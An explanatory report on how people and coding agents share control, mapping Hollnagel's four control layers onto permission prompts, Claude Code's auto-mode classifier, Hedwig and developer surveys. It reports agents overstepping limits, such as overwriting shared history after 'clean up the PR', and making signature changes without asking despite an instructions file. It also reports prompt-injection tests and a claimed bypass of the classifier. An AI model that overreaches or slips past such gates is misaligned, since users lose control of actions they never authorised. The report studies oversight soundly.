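# How people and AI agents divide control in coding and computer use

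## The four control layers and how a task is spread over them

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to choose the steps in software work, such as fixing a bug or adding a page to a website, and carries them out. A computer-use agent does similar work in a browser or on a desktop by reading the screen, moving the pointer, clicking and typing. A person usually starts the task by writing down what should happen, and may then approve every step, watch, make occasional corrections, or leave the agent unattended. How the person and agent divide control varies by product and user.

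The language model in an agent only produces text. A separate program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness sends the model the person's request and a description of the available tools. In a coding agent, these tools typically read a file, edit a file or run a command in a terminal; in a computer-use agent, they take a screenshot or click at a given point. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The harness checks the call against the current permissions, runs it, and adds the result to the text the model receives next, so the model can respond to a failed test or an unexpected pop-up window. This repeats until the model answers without a tool call, the person interrupts, or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. One request can lead to three tool calls or several hundred.

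An AI agent can take several hundred actions in response to one sentence, which raises the question of how much the person who wrote the sentence controls. Ethicists discuss this question under the term "meaningful human control". Answering it requires a way to describe who controls what, and research on cockpits, control rooms and cars provides one.

### Person and agent as one system

That research is called cognitive systems engineering. It took shape between the 1970s and the early 1980s, as computers spread through industry and accidents such as Three Mile Island made people ask how well operators and machines worked together. It analyses people and machines together as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that controls a process and is described by what it does. According to Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a person alone is a cognitive system, because they can change what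 they do based on experience, but not a joint one. A person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system, and so is a group of two or more people.

Baxter adds that analysts have to draw the boundary of the system themselves, based on its purpose and what they want to find out. For a developer with a coding agent, a narrow boundary includes the developer, the model and the harness. A wider one also includes the colleague who reviews the code and the company that chose the harness's default permissions. The answer to "who controls this?" can change with the choice of boundary, and neither boundary is the one correct choice.

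He also lists features, any one of which makes a joint system worth studying: getting a response from the machine may take more than a simple action, the machine may be partly unpredictable, or events may move at a pace the user doesn't set, which makes time scarce. A coding agent plausibly has all of them, because a good request takes some planning, the same request can lead to different work on different days, and the person has to keep up with the agent once it is running.

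### Four loops that run at once

The Extended Control Model (ECOM), from Hollnagel and Woods's *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), describes how a joint system keeps control of a process. It is built from cycles in which an understanding of the situation leads to an action, the action and outside disturbances change the process, and feedback from that change alters the understanding. ECOM stacks four of these cycles in layers called targeting, monitoring, regulating and tracking. Each layer supplies goals to the layers below it and receives feedback from them.

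Control engineering distinguishes two ways a loop can work, feedback and feedforward. Feedback control makes corrections after a result, as when a car drifts towards the line and the driver steers back. Feedforward control acts on a prediction, as when the driver sees a sign for a sharp bend and brakes before reaching it. Most human activity mixes the two, in proportions that vary with the layer.

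*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the layers with short phrases from the flight deck. The phrase for targeting is "heading for destination". In targeting, the crew choose an airport or a runway, weigh one goal against another, and think ahead to what bad weather or a damaged engine would mean. Targeting is the top layer of the model, so its goals come from the purpose of the flight. It passes down the destination and the criteria for a good flight, and information that the destination may no longer be sensible comes back up.

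Monitoring ("monitor flight path") turns those goals into a plan, then checks whether the plan still suits the aircraft and its surroundings. The crew ask for weather reports, check the fuel and rework the route. They respond to minor trouble with a new plan for the same goal and pass serious trouble up to the targeting layer. The name is a little misleading because it suggests only watching. Woltjer and colleagues renamed the layer "planning" for their second experiment to better match how pilots talk.

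Regulating ("reduce speed ahead") turns the plan into specific steps and target values, such as a heading, an altitude or a flap setting. It reports upwards whether the steps are achieving what the plan called for. Tracking ("adjust speed") works the controls to meet the target values, compares the readings with the targets, and corrects any difference. It passes its readings up to the regulating layer.

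*A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003), from a project at Saab Automobile, gives the clearest account of the time scale and kind of control at each layer. It describes driving with the same four loops and gives typical values for each.

| Layer | Flight-deck phrase | Kind of control in driving | Typical duration in driving | Automation in cars, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
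| Targeting | Heading for destination | Feedforward | Minutes, mostly before the journey | Low |
| Monitoring | Monitor flight path | Feedback and feedforward | Ten minutes to the whole journey | Low |
| Regulating | Reduce speed ahead | Mostly feedback, some anticipation | One second to one minute | Medium |
| Tracking | Adjust speed | Feedback | Under one second, continuously | High |

The layers are not neatly ordered from slow to fast. A driver sets a destination in a few minutes and then follows it for hours, with no simple signal that the choice was right. Hollnagel and colleagues write that drivers judge their progress towards the goal loosely, by estimating the distance left, and may reconsider the goal just because they see a landmark or suddenly feel uneasy about where they are. At the other end, skilled drivers keep their lane with little effort and hardly any attention.

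The loops run at the same time. Earlier work on driving also used levels, and in 1985 Michon asked for a model in which control switches between them at the right moment. Hollnagel and colleagues object that this leaves control on only one level at a time, while a driver may be keeping the car in its lane, overtaking, and thinking about fuel and arrival time all at once. On their account, the car and driver are in control only if they are in control on every level together. A change on one level can also cause trouble on another. A new arrival time, set at the top level, may lead to riskier overtaking further down, and a safety system that cuts in at the tracking level may disrupt what the driver was doing at the regulating level.

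The layers also belong to the joint system, and the model does not assign any of them to the human or the machine. Tracking, for example, can be done by either the pilot or the autopilot. Woltjer and colleagues treat dividing the work as part of the work. In their scheme, deciding whether the crew or the autopilot performs a function counts as monitoring, and assigning a single tracking task to one of them counts as regulating. Handing over a control loop or taking it back is therefore an act of control on a higher loop.

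Woltjer and colleagues do not discuss language models, and the earlier applications of Hollnagel's control models that they cite are in fields such as air traffic control, driving, ship traffic and hospital care. This report applies the four layers to coding agents by analogy, in the example that follows and in later cases.

In an invented example, a developer notices that a page of invoices leaves out the last day of each month. She tells the agent to fix it, leave the database structure alone, and stop when all the tests pass. Setting this goal, limit and definition of done is targeting. Monitoring includes planning to reproduce the fault, find the faulty query and write a test for it. It also includes discovering, ten minutes in, that the fault is in a date function used by four other pages, so the plan has to change. Regulating is choosing to open one file, alter one comparison and run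 a dozen tests. Tracking is running the tests, reading an error, adding a missing bracket and running them again.

The developer alone does the targeting here, and the agent does nearly all the regulating and tracking. Monitoring is harder to assign. If the agent mentions the four other pages and changes its plan, it has done the monitoring. If the developer is reading along and types "careful, the tax report uses that function too", she has done some of it as well. If she types the correct line herself, she takes over tracking for half a minute.

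The durations from driving don't apply to agents. An agent's fastest loop takes as long as its tools take, which may be a fraction of a second to read a file or half an hour to run a large set of tests. An activity's layer depends on what it does for the whole task, not on how long it lasts. The exact number of layers also matters little. Woltjer and colleagues quote Hollnagel and Woods as saying that the model depends on having several layers but not on a specific number, and they tried three and five before settling on four.

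### Flight crews and unexpected events

The 2026 study is, as far as the researchers know, the fullest test of the model on a flight deck so far, and it bears on what happens when the layers stop informing one another. The researchers worried that reliable automation makes failures on airliners so rare that crews get little practice at being surprised. They therefore surprised real airline crews in a full-flight research simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, pairing a captain and a first officer from the same company where possible.

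The first experiment had data from 12 crews, who flew a simulator set up as a Boeing 747. On the final approach the wind rose and shifted, and the wind and poor visibility forced every crew to break off the landing and go around. During the climb the autopilot quietly stopped following the commanded heading. Then birds struck, engine 1 failed, and engines 3 and 4 surged and stalled until the crew reduced their thrust. The crews could choose what to do next.

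The second experiment, with data from 10 crews, simulated an Airbus A330 flight out of Amsterdam. About nine minutes after departure, the oil in engine 2 began to overheat, and unless the crew dealt with it, a warning followed that called for shutting the engine down. Lightning then caused a fault in the other engine's thrust lever and made the automatic thrust control unreliable. The scenario's designers had invented this failure, so no aircraft manual describes it. Meanwhile, a storm front was approaching Amsterdam. Returning there was convenient for the airline's operations, but other airports had better weather.

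The researchers transcribed video and audio from the cockpit and assigned each activity to a layer. Three raters developed the classification on recordings of two crews and then extended it, reaching full agreement as they went. For instance, considering another runway counted as targeting, and calling out a current value counted as regulating. For the first experiment, they also judged each crew's control mode on a scale from scrambled (too little time, near-random choices) through opportunistic and tactical to strategic (ample time, choices based on prediction). Three aviation industry experts scored the crews by the percentage of expected actions they carried out.

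Crews that moved between the layers more often tended to score better. Crew 6 in the first experiment evaluated, acted, evaluated again, acted again and then recapped. The experts gave it 71% for handling the engines and 75% for the second approach. Crew 12 got stuck at the bottom layers, where its actions never led it to reconsider the plan. It acted at once, evaluated little, and ran out of time because it turned early for the runway, scoring 14% and 13% on the same two tasks. Crew 5 got stuck at the top layers instead. It discussed its engines at length without making a decision, a pattern the researchers labelled "discussion and inaction", and scored 29%.

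The autopilot failure shows how control of a layer can move between pilots and automation. Crew 6 had already switched the autopilot off before the heading fault, so it did not encounter the fault in the usual way. It later decided to switch the autopilot back on to lighten its workload, and checked how it performed. Crews 10 and 12 switched it off when they found that it was not working and did not reconsider, probably because they had seen it fail. Crew 10 was still among the best performers on the second approach, but after one bad experience its pilots kept controlling that loop by hand when they had plenty else to do.

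In the second experiment, the four crews that went to Brussels scored highest on the experts' items about anticipation and gathered information early about matters that would affect the rest of the flight. In the first five minutes after the decision to abandon the flight, actions made up about 24% of their coded activities, compared with 48% for the crews that landed in Amsterdam. The rest was planning. Between that decision and the final choice of airport, the Amsterdam crews planned much more than the Brussels crews (90 planning activities against 23). But several of them focused too long on short-term matters such as the engines and the descent, and considered where to land only when they were nearly there and the weather had worsened. Others chose Amsterdam quickly, with little information.

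These results are only suggestive. The researchers ran no statistical tests. For the engine and approach analysis they deliberately picked nine of the 12 crews from the lower and higher ends of the scores, which makes any contrast look larger. The layer counts for the second experiment also cover only nine crews. Scores and control ratings match only loosely in places. Three crews scored 57% on the engines, but the researchers rated one crew's control as opportunistic, another's as tactical and the third's as close to strategic. In the second experiment, crews with better scores tended to do less regulating relative to planning, yet crew 107, which had the lowest ratio of regulating to planning, met only two of the six anticipation items.

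The comparison is also partly circular. One of the six items was whether the crew avoided landing at Amsterdam, so the airport and the score were bound to agree to some extent. Without that item, the weakest Brussels crew ties with the best of the other crews at three out of five. The general pattern still holds, but the groups are less distinct than the grouping suggests.

The study is even weaker evidence about software agents. Its joint systems consisted of two trained pilots, sitting side by side, and an autopilot that holds the values someone sets. A language model can draw up the plan as well as carry it out, and the person using it may have no training in supervising it. An aircraft also keeps moving while its crew talk, whereas work on source code can usually be paused. Only a hypothesis can fairly be carried over from aviation to software: things go wrong when information from the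 lower loops does not reach whoever can change the plan or the goal. A developer who sets the goal and hears nothing until the agent reports success is exposed to that kind of failure, and so is an agent that keeps repairing small errors in pursuit of a plan that no longer makes sense.

### Why role names are not enough

A more familiar way to describe the division of work is by the person's role. Feng and others distinguish five roles for users of AI agents, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These labels help indicate how much a product requires of its user, but they don't specify which loop the person closes.

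The label "approver" shows the difficulty, because it can refer to decisions at three different layers. An approver who reads a proposed plan and accepts it before work begins is making a decision at the monitoring layer. One who is asked forty times in an afternoon whether the agent may run a certain command is regulating, because each answer concerns only the next step. One who decides whether the finished change does what the customer wanted is targeting, because that decision applies the definition of done. These approvers differ greatly in how much they influence the result and in what they need to know to use that influence well. Likewise, an observer may follow the terminal line by line or read a summary on Friday.

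Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, make a related criticism of the best-known scales of automation, which go back to Thomas Sheridan, who also introduced the idea of supervisory control. These scales have a single dimension, running from a machine that does little to one that acts alone and tells the operator nothing. Lundberg and Johansson are concerned with operators who work with several automated systems at once, some nested inside others, whose degree of automation can change during the job. A developer is in a similar position when their agent starts a second agent, which then runs an automatic build.

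In their remedy, the Joint Control Framework, the analyst maps the process, identifies the levels of cognitive control at which each party operates, from overarching goals down to specific actions, and then lays out the interaction over time in a notation called the Score. The Score marks points at which a person can perceive something about the process, decide what to do, or act on it. They discuss the framework using an episode from an air traffic control tower simulator and a work procedure from a design for managing drone traffic. Like ECOM, the framework records changes in who controls what, but with more focus on when and where control passes between the parties.

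Lundberg and Johansson also give a reason against relying on ECOM alone. They distinguish active control, in which somebody continuously keeps a process within its limits, from control by embedding the process in a structure that keeps it there. They place the work of Hollnagel and Woods under active control, and associate structures and delegation with a different tradition, that of Jens Rasmussen. People who use agents exercise both kinds of control. A developer controls actively when she types a correction in the middle of a task, and builds a structure when she configures the harness to refuse any command that touches the live database. The structure works whether or not she is watching.

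ECOM can accommodate the second case if the restriction counts as a limit set in advance at the targeting layer. But ECOM explains how goals pass down more fully than how they are enforced. A diagram of the four layers would look the same whether "Do not touch the live database" is a sentence in the request, which the AI model can misread or lose track of, or a rule in the harness, which blocks the call.

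To decide which layer a person or an agent occupies in a given case, one can ask of each loop who sets the reference value (the state the loop is supposed to reach), who sees the feedback, and who can change the action. In a car with cruise control, for example, the driver sets a speed of 110 kilometres an hour, and the controller compares it with the measured speed and adjusts the throttle. The controller therefore closes the tracking loop. The driver is regulating, because they chose the speed and can see when the traffic ahead requires a different one.

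With agents, the three answers are often different parties. A person who can see every command but cannot stop one can only watch at the tracking layer. A person who has a stop button but sees only a progress bar can act on a hunch or on elapsed time, but not on feedback from the loop. When two parties can both see the feedback and change the action, they share the layer, and it matters a good deal whether each knows what the other is doing.

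The rule does not mention time, a gap that Lundberg and Johansson's perception, decision and action points help to fill. Suppose an agent with access to a mailbox sends 500 messages overnight to the wrong list of customers. Its owner has a record of every message and had a working stop button throughout, so in principle he could see the feedback and change the action. But he was asleep while the agent was sending the messages, and by the time he read the record, they had all gone out.

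## Permission prompts in coding agents: approval by the person or by a second model

The owner of the mail agent could have stopped it, but he was asleep when it acted. A permission prompt avoids this problem because the harness shows the person a proposed tool call and runs it only if they approve. This is called action approval, and until August 2026 it was the usual default in Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Since then, Anthropic has moved most new sessions to a mode in which a second model decides whether to approve calls. How much control people lose through this change depends on how much the prompts gave them.

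### A billing test in ten steps

In an invented example, a subscription company's billing program fails an automated test. In the test, a customer cancels a $50 plan with 10 days of a 31-day month left. The exact credit is $16.129 and the test expects $16.13, but the program returns $16.12 because it cuts off fractions of a cent instead of rounding them. The developer writes to the agent, "Fix the failing billing test without changing the public interface." The public interface consists of the functions that other programs call, including the inputs they accept and the form of what they return.

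The table covers ten steps of the agent's work. The third column describes a session in which the developer answers a prompt for each edit and each command. Claude Code's Manual mode works roughly like this, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*. The last column describes the same work under auto-approve, without prompts. The layers again apply by analogy, and a reader could argue a few of the rows differently.

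| Step | Layer | Developer answers every prompt | Auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the failing test and the billing code | Regulating | Agent, no prompt | Agent |
| 2. Runs the test and reads the wrong amount | Tracking | Agent, after a yes | Agent |
| 3. Decides to round to the nearest cent in a helper function | Monitoring | Agent, no prompt | Agent |
| 4. Edits the helper function | Regulating | Agent; shared if the developer reads the change | Agent |
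| 5. Runs the test, which stops with an error about a missing import | Tracking | Agent, after a yes | Agent |
| 6. Adds the import and reruns the test, which passes | Tracking | Agent, after two yeses | Agent |
| 7. Runs all the tests and finds two new failures | Monitoring | Agent; shared if the developer reads the output | Agent |
| 8. Restores the helper and writes a separate rounding function for credits | Monitoring, then regulating | Agent changes the plan; developer sees only the edit | Agent |
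| 9. Asks to run `make samples` | Regulating in form, targeting in effect | Developer | Agent |
| 10. Reports that all the tests pass | Targeting | Developer accepts or rejects the work | Developer |

The two failures in step 7 have different causes. Refunds use the same helper function, and the refund test expects the amounts the helper used to return. The agent could have added a rounding option to the helper, but other programs call it and the developer had ruled out that change, so the agent writes a private function instead. The other failing test compares finished invoices with 40 stored samples from the old code. `make samples` rebuilds those samples with the new code and reruns the tests, so the comparison will pass whatever the new code does. Rebuilding them may well be right, since the old samples contain the wrong cent. But it changes what counts as a correct invoice, which is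 a targeting decision, and the prompt covers only whether a two-word command may run.

The developer has to say yes eight times to approve everything. If she does so without reading, both sessions end with the same code, and the agent has controlled the same layers in both. If she reads, she can take part in regulating at steps 4 and 8 and in monitoring at step 7, where the output shows that refunds have broken. Under auto-approve, she writes the request and judges the result. She can still inspect the whole change at the end, but by then the agent has already decided what to do about the samples.

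The agent chose a plan at step 3 and changed it at step 8. Neither choice produced a permission prompt, because choosing a plan isn't a tool call, so the developer could only work out the plan from the edits that followed. People often summarise this way of working as "the person sets the goals and approves the actions", which leaves out the planning in between.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. The user can also ask for changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since most single commands are harmless and should be approved. Still, the gap suggests that people have more to contribute when they review a plan than a single command.

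### When approval is more than a veto

At step 4 the developer has seen the failing test, and the prompt shows her the diff (the lines that the edit would remove and add). If she also remembers that refunds use this helper, she can refuse the edit and tell the agent to put the rounding somewhere else, and so set the next step herself. Whether she refuses or approves, she takes part in the regulating layer because she is choosing between two courses she understands.

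At step 9 she has much less information. She can refuse, but she doesn't know what the command would change or what the agent would do instead. Refusing stops only this step and leaves the agent to choose the next one, so she has only a veto. The two cases differ in whether the approver sees the feedback that led to the proposal, knows of an alternative, and can get the agent to take it. This depends on the person as well as the prompt, so the same prompt can be a real decision for the colleague who wrote the billing code and only a veto for someone who joined last week.

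A veto can still be useful. A person can refuse a command that would wipe a customer database without taking part in regulating the work, and if they reliably refuse that command, approving several hundred others does no harm. The argument for prompts as a safety measure rests on this reasoning, which assumes that the person will notice the command and that its text shows what it does.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5%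 after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful near their own production data. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more alert. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also paid for the study and had a replacement for the prompts to launch. Even with generous allowances for these limitations, a refusal rate of one in seven is far too low for a safety measure that relies on refusals.

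An approver can't always tell from a command's text whether it will do harm. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. To measure the problem, they built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a harmful tool, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. An approving model that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

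The researchers then gave the approver a report of what each command did. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose changes it can undo, and lists the files the command altered and the connections it attempted. With that report, the same model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. The approver in these tests was a model, and the researchers ran each task once, so how much such a report would help a person remains a guess. For `make samples`, it would at least show that stored invoices had changed and by how much, so the developer could see that she was deciding whether to allow those changes.

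### What developers report about their own approvals

Evidence about practice on real projects comes from a different group. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They recruited people who currently use coding agents, partly through LinkedIn and referrals and partly through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of 583 submissions, they removed 122 for reasons such as missed attention checks, duplicates and admitted bots. They then removed 251 more, all from LinkedIn and referrals, that respondents had finished in under 13 minutes. They examined 38 of the remaining 210 by hand and dropped seven, including one whose open answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

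The researchers had to screen responses strictly because bots can now fill in paid surveys, though a time limit also excludes honest people who answer quickly. The answers are self-reports about the previous month, so they reflect what developers remember and are willing to admit about habits they may not notice. The researchers didn't aim for a representative sample. Most respondents lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

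Just over half of the respondents (105 of 202) said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference is not statistically significant, and the groups are too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. Still, many developers who read the code carefully don't read the prompts with the same care.

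The threshold of "at least one of seven types" is also low. For individual types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. The researchers point out that quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action can be sensible. They also didn't ask about allowlists, the standing permissions that stop a prompt from appearing.

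Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve the remaining prompts without close review. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval habits for the seven action types, and more autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations. These correlations were weak to moderate (0.16 to 0.43), and a generally relaxed attitude could explain both. The researchers found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This association remained after the researchers controlled for how much people used agents.

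Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to give little scrutiny to four of the action types, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files, before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the argument that approvers need to see what a step will change, although careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize requests.

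Developers' reasons for interrupting an agent are more informative about control than their approvals. About 57% of developers watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Fewer had stepped in because the agent was about to touch a file it shouldn't (35%) or run a risky command (34%).

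In terms of the four layers, the three common reasons concern the goal, the plan and the limits, which belong to targeting and monitoring, while the prompts concern single commands, at a lower layer. This suggests that people do much of their steering when they watch and interrupt. The lower figures may have another explanation. Most respondents (63%) had set their agents to ask or warn before risky actions, so a prompt may have dealt with a risky command before anyone needed to interrupt.

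Only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so few can later catch what they approved too quickly. A developer who reads the finished code will see a bad edit, but won't see that a command sent a file to an outside server.

### A second model at the gate

Anthropic responded to inattentive approval with auto mode, in which a second model decides in the person's place whether each proposed action may run. The company calls this model a classifier. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the default for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan.

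Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from earlier in 2026, describes three groups of actions, only one of which the classifier reviews. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that match a standing permission the user has set up, except for very broad permissions, which the harness suspends. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Everything else goes to the classifier, including terminal commands, web requests, changes outside the project folder and requests to start other agents.

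The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also strips out the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. A quick first pass, which Anthropic tuned to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes or no without reasoning. If the answer is no, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step. It works out what the action would do, checks it against a list of things to block, looks for exceptions, and decides whether the user authorised it. The default list has more than twenty rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of stored data, sending internal data externally, switching off logging and deploying to production.

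In auto mode, few decisions reach the person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person about each action. Rules that users write to force a prompt for particular actions still apply. The classifier is designed to always block a few actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and a user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

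According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request calls for them. In the survey of 203 developers, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Clarifying questions carry information from the lower loops up to the person who set the goal. A developer who turns on auto mode to avoid approving test runs is therefore also asked fewer questions about what she wanted.

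In the billing example, the classifier would review the test runs and `make samples`. It would not review the edits at steps 4, 6 and 8, because they fall inside the project folder, so auto mode would not have stopped the agent if it had changed the public interface. `make samples` would probably pass as well. It touches only project files, and the classifier would not have the test output that explains why the agent is running it. The classifier checks for damage and overreach, so the developer still has to check that the invoices are correct.

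### How often the reviewing model gets it wrong

A reviewer can fail by letting a dangerous action through (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). Anthropic has published figures for both, from several tests that measured different things.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that users approve | 97% | Anthropic, from Claude Code usage |
| Planted dangerous commands that people missed | 86.4% | Vendor for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers |
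| The same commands, missed by auto mode | 11% | Anthropic, from the same study |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 17% | Anthropic, 52 actions from employees' sessions, at launch |
| Attempts to leak data missed | 5.7% | Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts, at launch |
| Synthetic attacks missed | 12%, then 7% after changes | Apollo Research, an AI safety company, in a pilot with Anthropic |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | Anthropic, 10,000 real tool calls by employees, at launch |

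The 11% and the 17% come from different kinds of danger. The vendor's planted commands were obviously dangerous, while the 52 actions came from sessions in which an agent had tried to be helpful and gone further than its user wanted. Because the sample is small, the 17% miss rate (nine actions) is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. Still, these 52 cases are the closest to what goes wrong for ordinary users, and Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number".

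In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had said something like "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

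The false-alarm rate comes from the same launch tests, and the August post gives no newer figure. At 0.4%, a user whose work resembles that of Anthropic's employees would see one wrong block in about 250 actions. The quick first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions but missed only 6.6% of the 52 overreaching ones. The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the overreaching actions through.

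Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode and may have done so according to the task. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flag more trivial matters in auto mode sessions, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

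Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tested auto mode against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a page or file that it will read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same models without auto mode or any permission checks. The models already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

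Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it still let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he asked for independent confirmation of the injection result. Later in August, he reported security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time. Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode independently, and harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks. But they had to use an OpenAI model as the reviewer and a Chinese company's model as the agent, so their result describes the design, not the rate that Claude Code users can expect.

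Whether auto mode is an improvement usually depends on how carefully the person it replaces reviews commands. The published evidence favours the classifier by a wide margin over someone who clicks through prompts. In the planted-command test, it blocked 800 commands that a person approved and missed six that a person caught. At launch, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. Many developers probably review carefully at some times and click through at others. In the survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, but only a minority did so for any single type.

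### Which layer the reviewing model holds, and who writes its rules

The classifier reviews a proposed step and can block it, but it doesn't choose the next step. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so it lacks the feedback needed to close a regulating or tracking loop. On the four layers, it is therefore a gate on the regulating layer, where it replaces the inattentive approver. Like monitoring, it compares what the agent is doing with what the user asked for, but it checks only whether the agent is exceeding its permissions. It won't stop an agent that follows the wrong plan within those permissions.

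A human approver has her own sense of what is acceptable, but the classifier needs written rules. Anthropic supplies most of these through fixed instructions and default rules, and its configuration guide explains how others can add to them. Users and organisations can name the servers and code repositories they trust, and add things to block and exceptions to allow. They write these in ordinary prose, as if describing their systems to a new engineer, and the classifier interprets them. The classifier also reads the same project instructions file as the agent, so a line such as "never force push" affects both.

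The classifier also considers what the user says in the session. If she describes an action directly and specifically, her description overrides most of the block rules, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" does not. An instruction at the targeting layer can therefore also grant permission for an action, and the errors over consent arise when the model has to judge how much an instruction permits.

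An organisation can add rules that its developers can't delete, though a developer's exception may still override some of them. For limits that nobody may loosen, Anthropic tells organisations to use deny rules, which the harness applies before the classifier sees the action. A user who never opens any of these settings leaves approval decisions to Anthropic, which chose the limits and applies them through the model and the harness. An analysis that covers only the developer, the model and the harness would miss the company's role.

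### Limits that software enforces and limits that a model interprets

Hedwig, an experimental coding agent designed to learn how often its user wants to be consulted, also distinguishes deny rules from prose instructions (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026, *Hedwig*). When a developer adds a rule in plain language, Hedwig classifies it as a hard constraint or as guidance and shows the developer its decision. "Never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a hard constraint, which the harness enforces whatever the model does. A request to reuse existing helper functions and avoid new files becomes guidance, which the model receives as text and weighs along with the rest of its input.

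In one test, the researchers gave Claude Code an instructions file written as if by a cautious developer. The file required the agent to ask before adding public functions or changing a function's signature (its declared inputs and outputs). A judging model decided that four of the agent's 11 changes called for a question. Claude Code asked about two of them and made the other two, both signature changes, without asking. Hedwig asked about all four, and about two others that needed no question. Its questions came from a small statistical model in the harness that learns from past approvals and refusals, so the coding model could not skip them.

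The test used an imaginary developer and one run per setting. Hedwig began with 60 simulated decisions to learn from, while Claude Code began with none. Shukla and colleagues call the test illustrative, but it shows that an agent can fail to follow a written instruction like the one in the billing request.

The model has to interpret the instruction "without changing the public interface." A harness can only enforce a limit that software can check, which here is cruder than what the developer meant. She could have it ask for her approval before any edit to the file that holds the public functions, but she would then get prompts for edits to that file that leave the interface alone, and none if the agent changed the interface from another file.

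## Who plans, who executes and who watches in everyday coding sessions

In the billing task, the instruction not to change the public interface settled one question but left many others open, such as where to put the rounding and which tests to run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes such decisions in ordinary use, based on about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

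### Counting decisions

For privacy reasons, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read the individual transcripts in place of the researchers. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each one as planning or execution. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use or which commands to run. The model then credited each decision to either the person or Claude, which gave the person's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions in each session.

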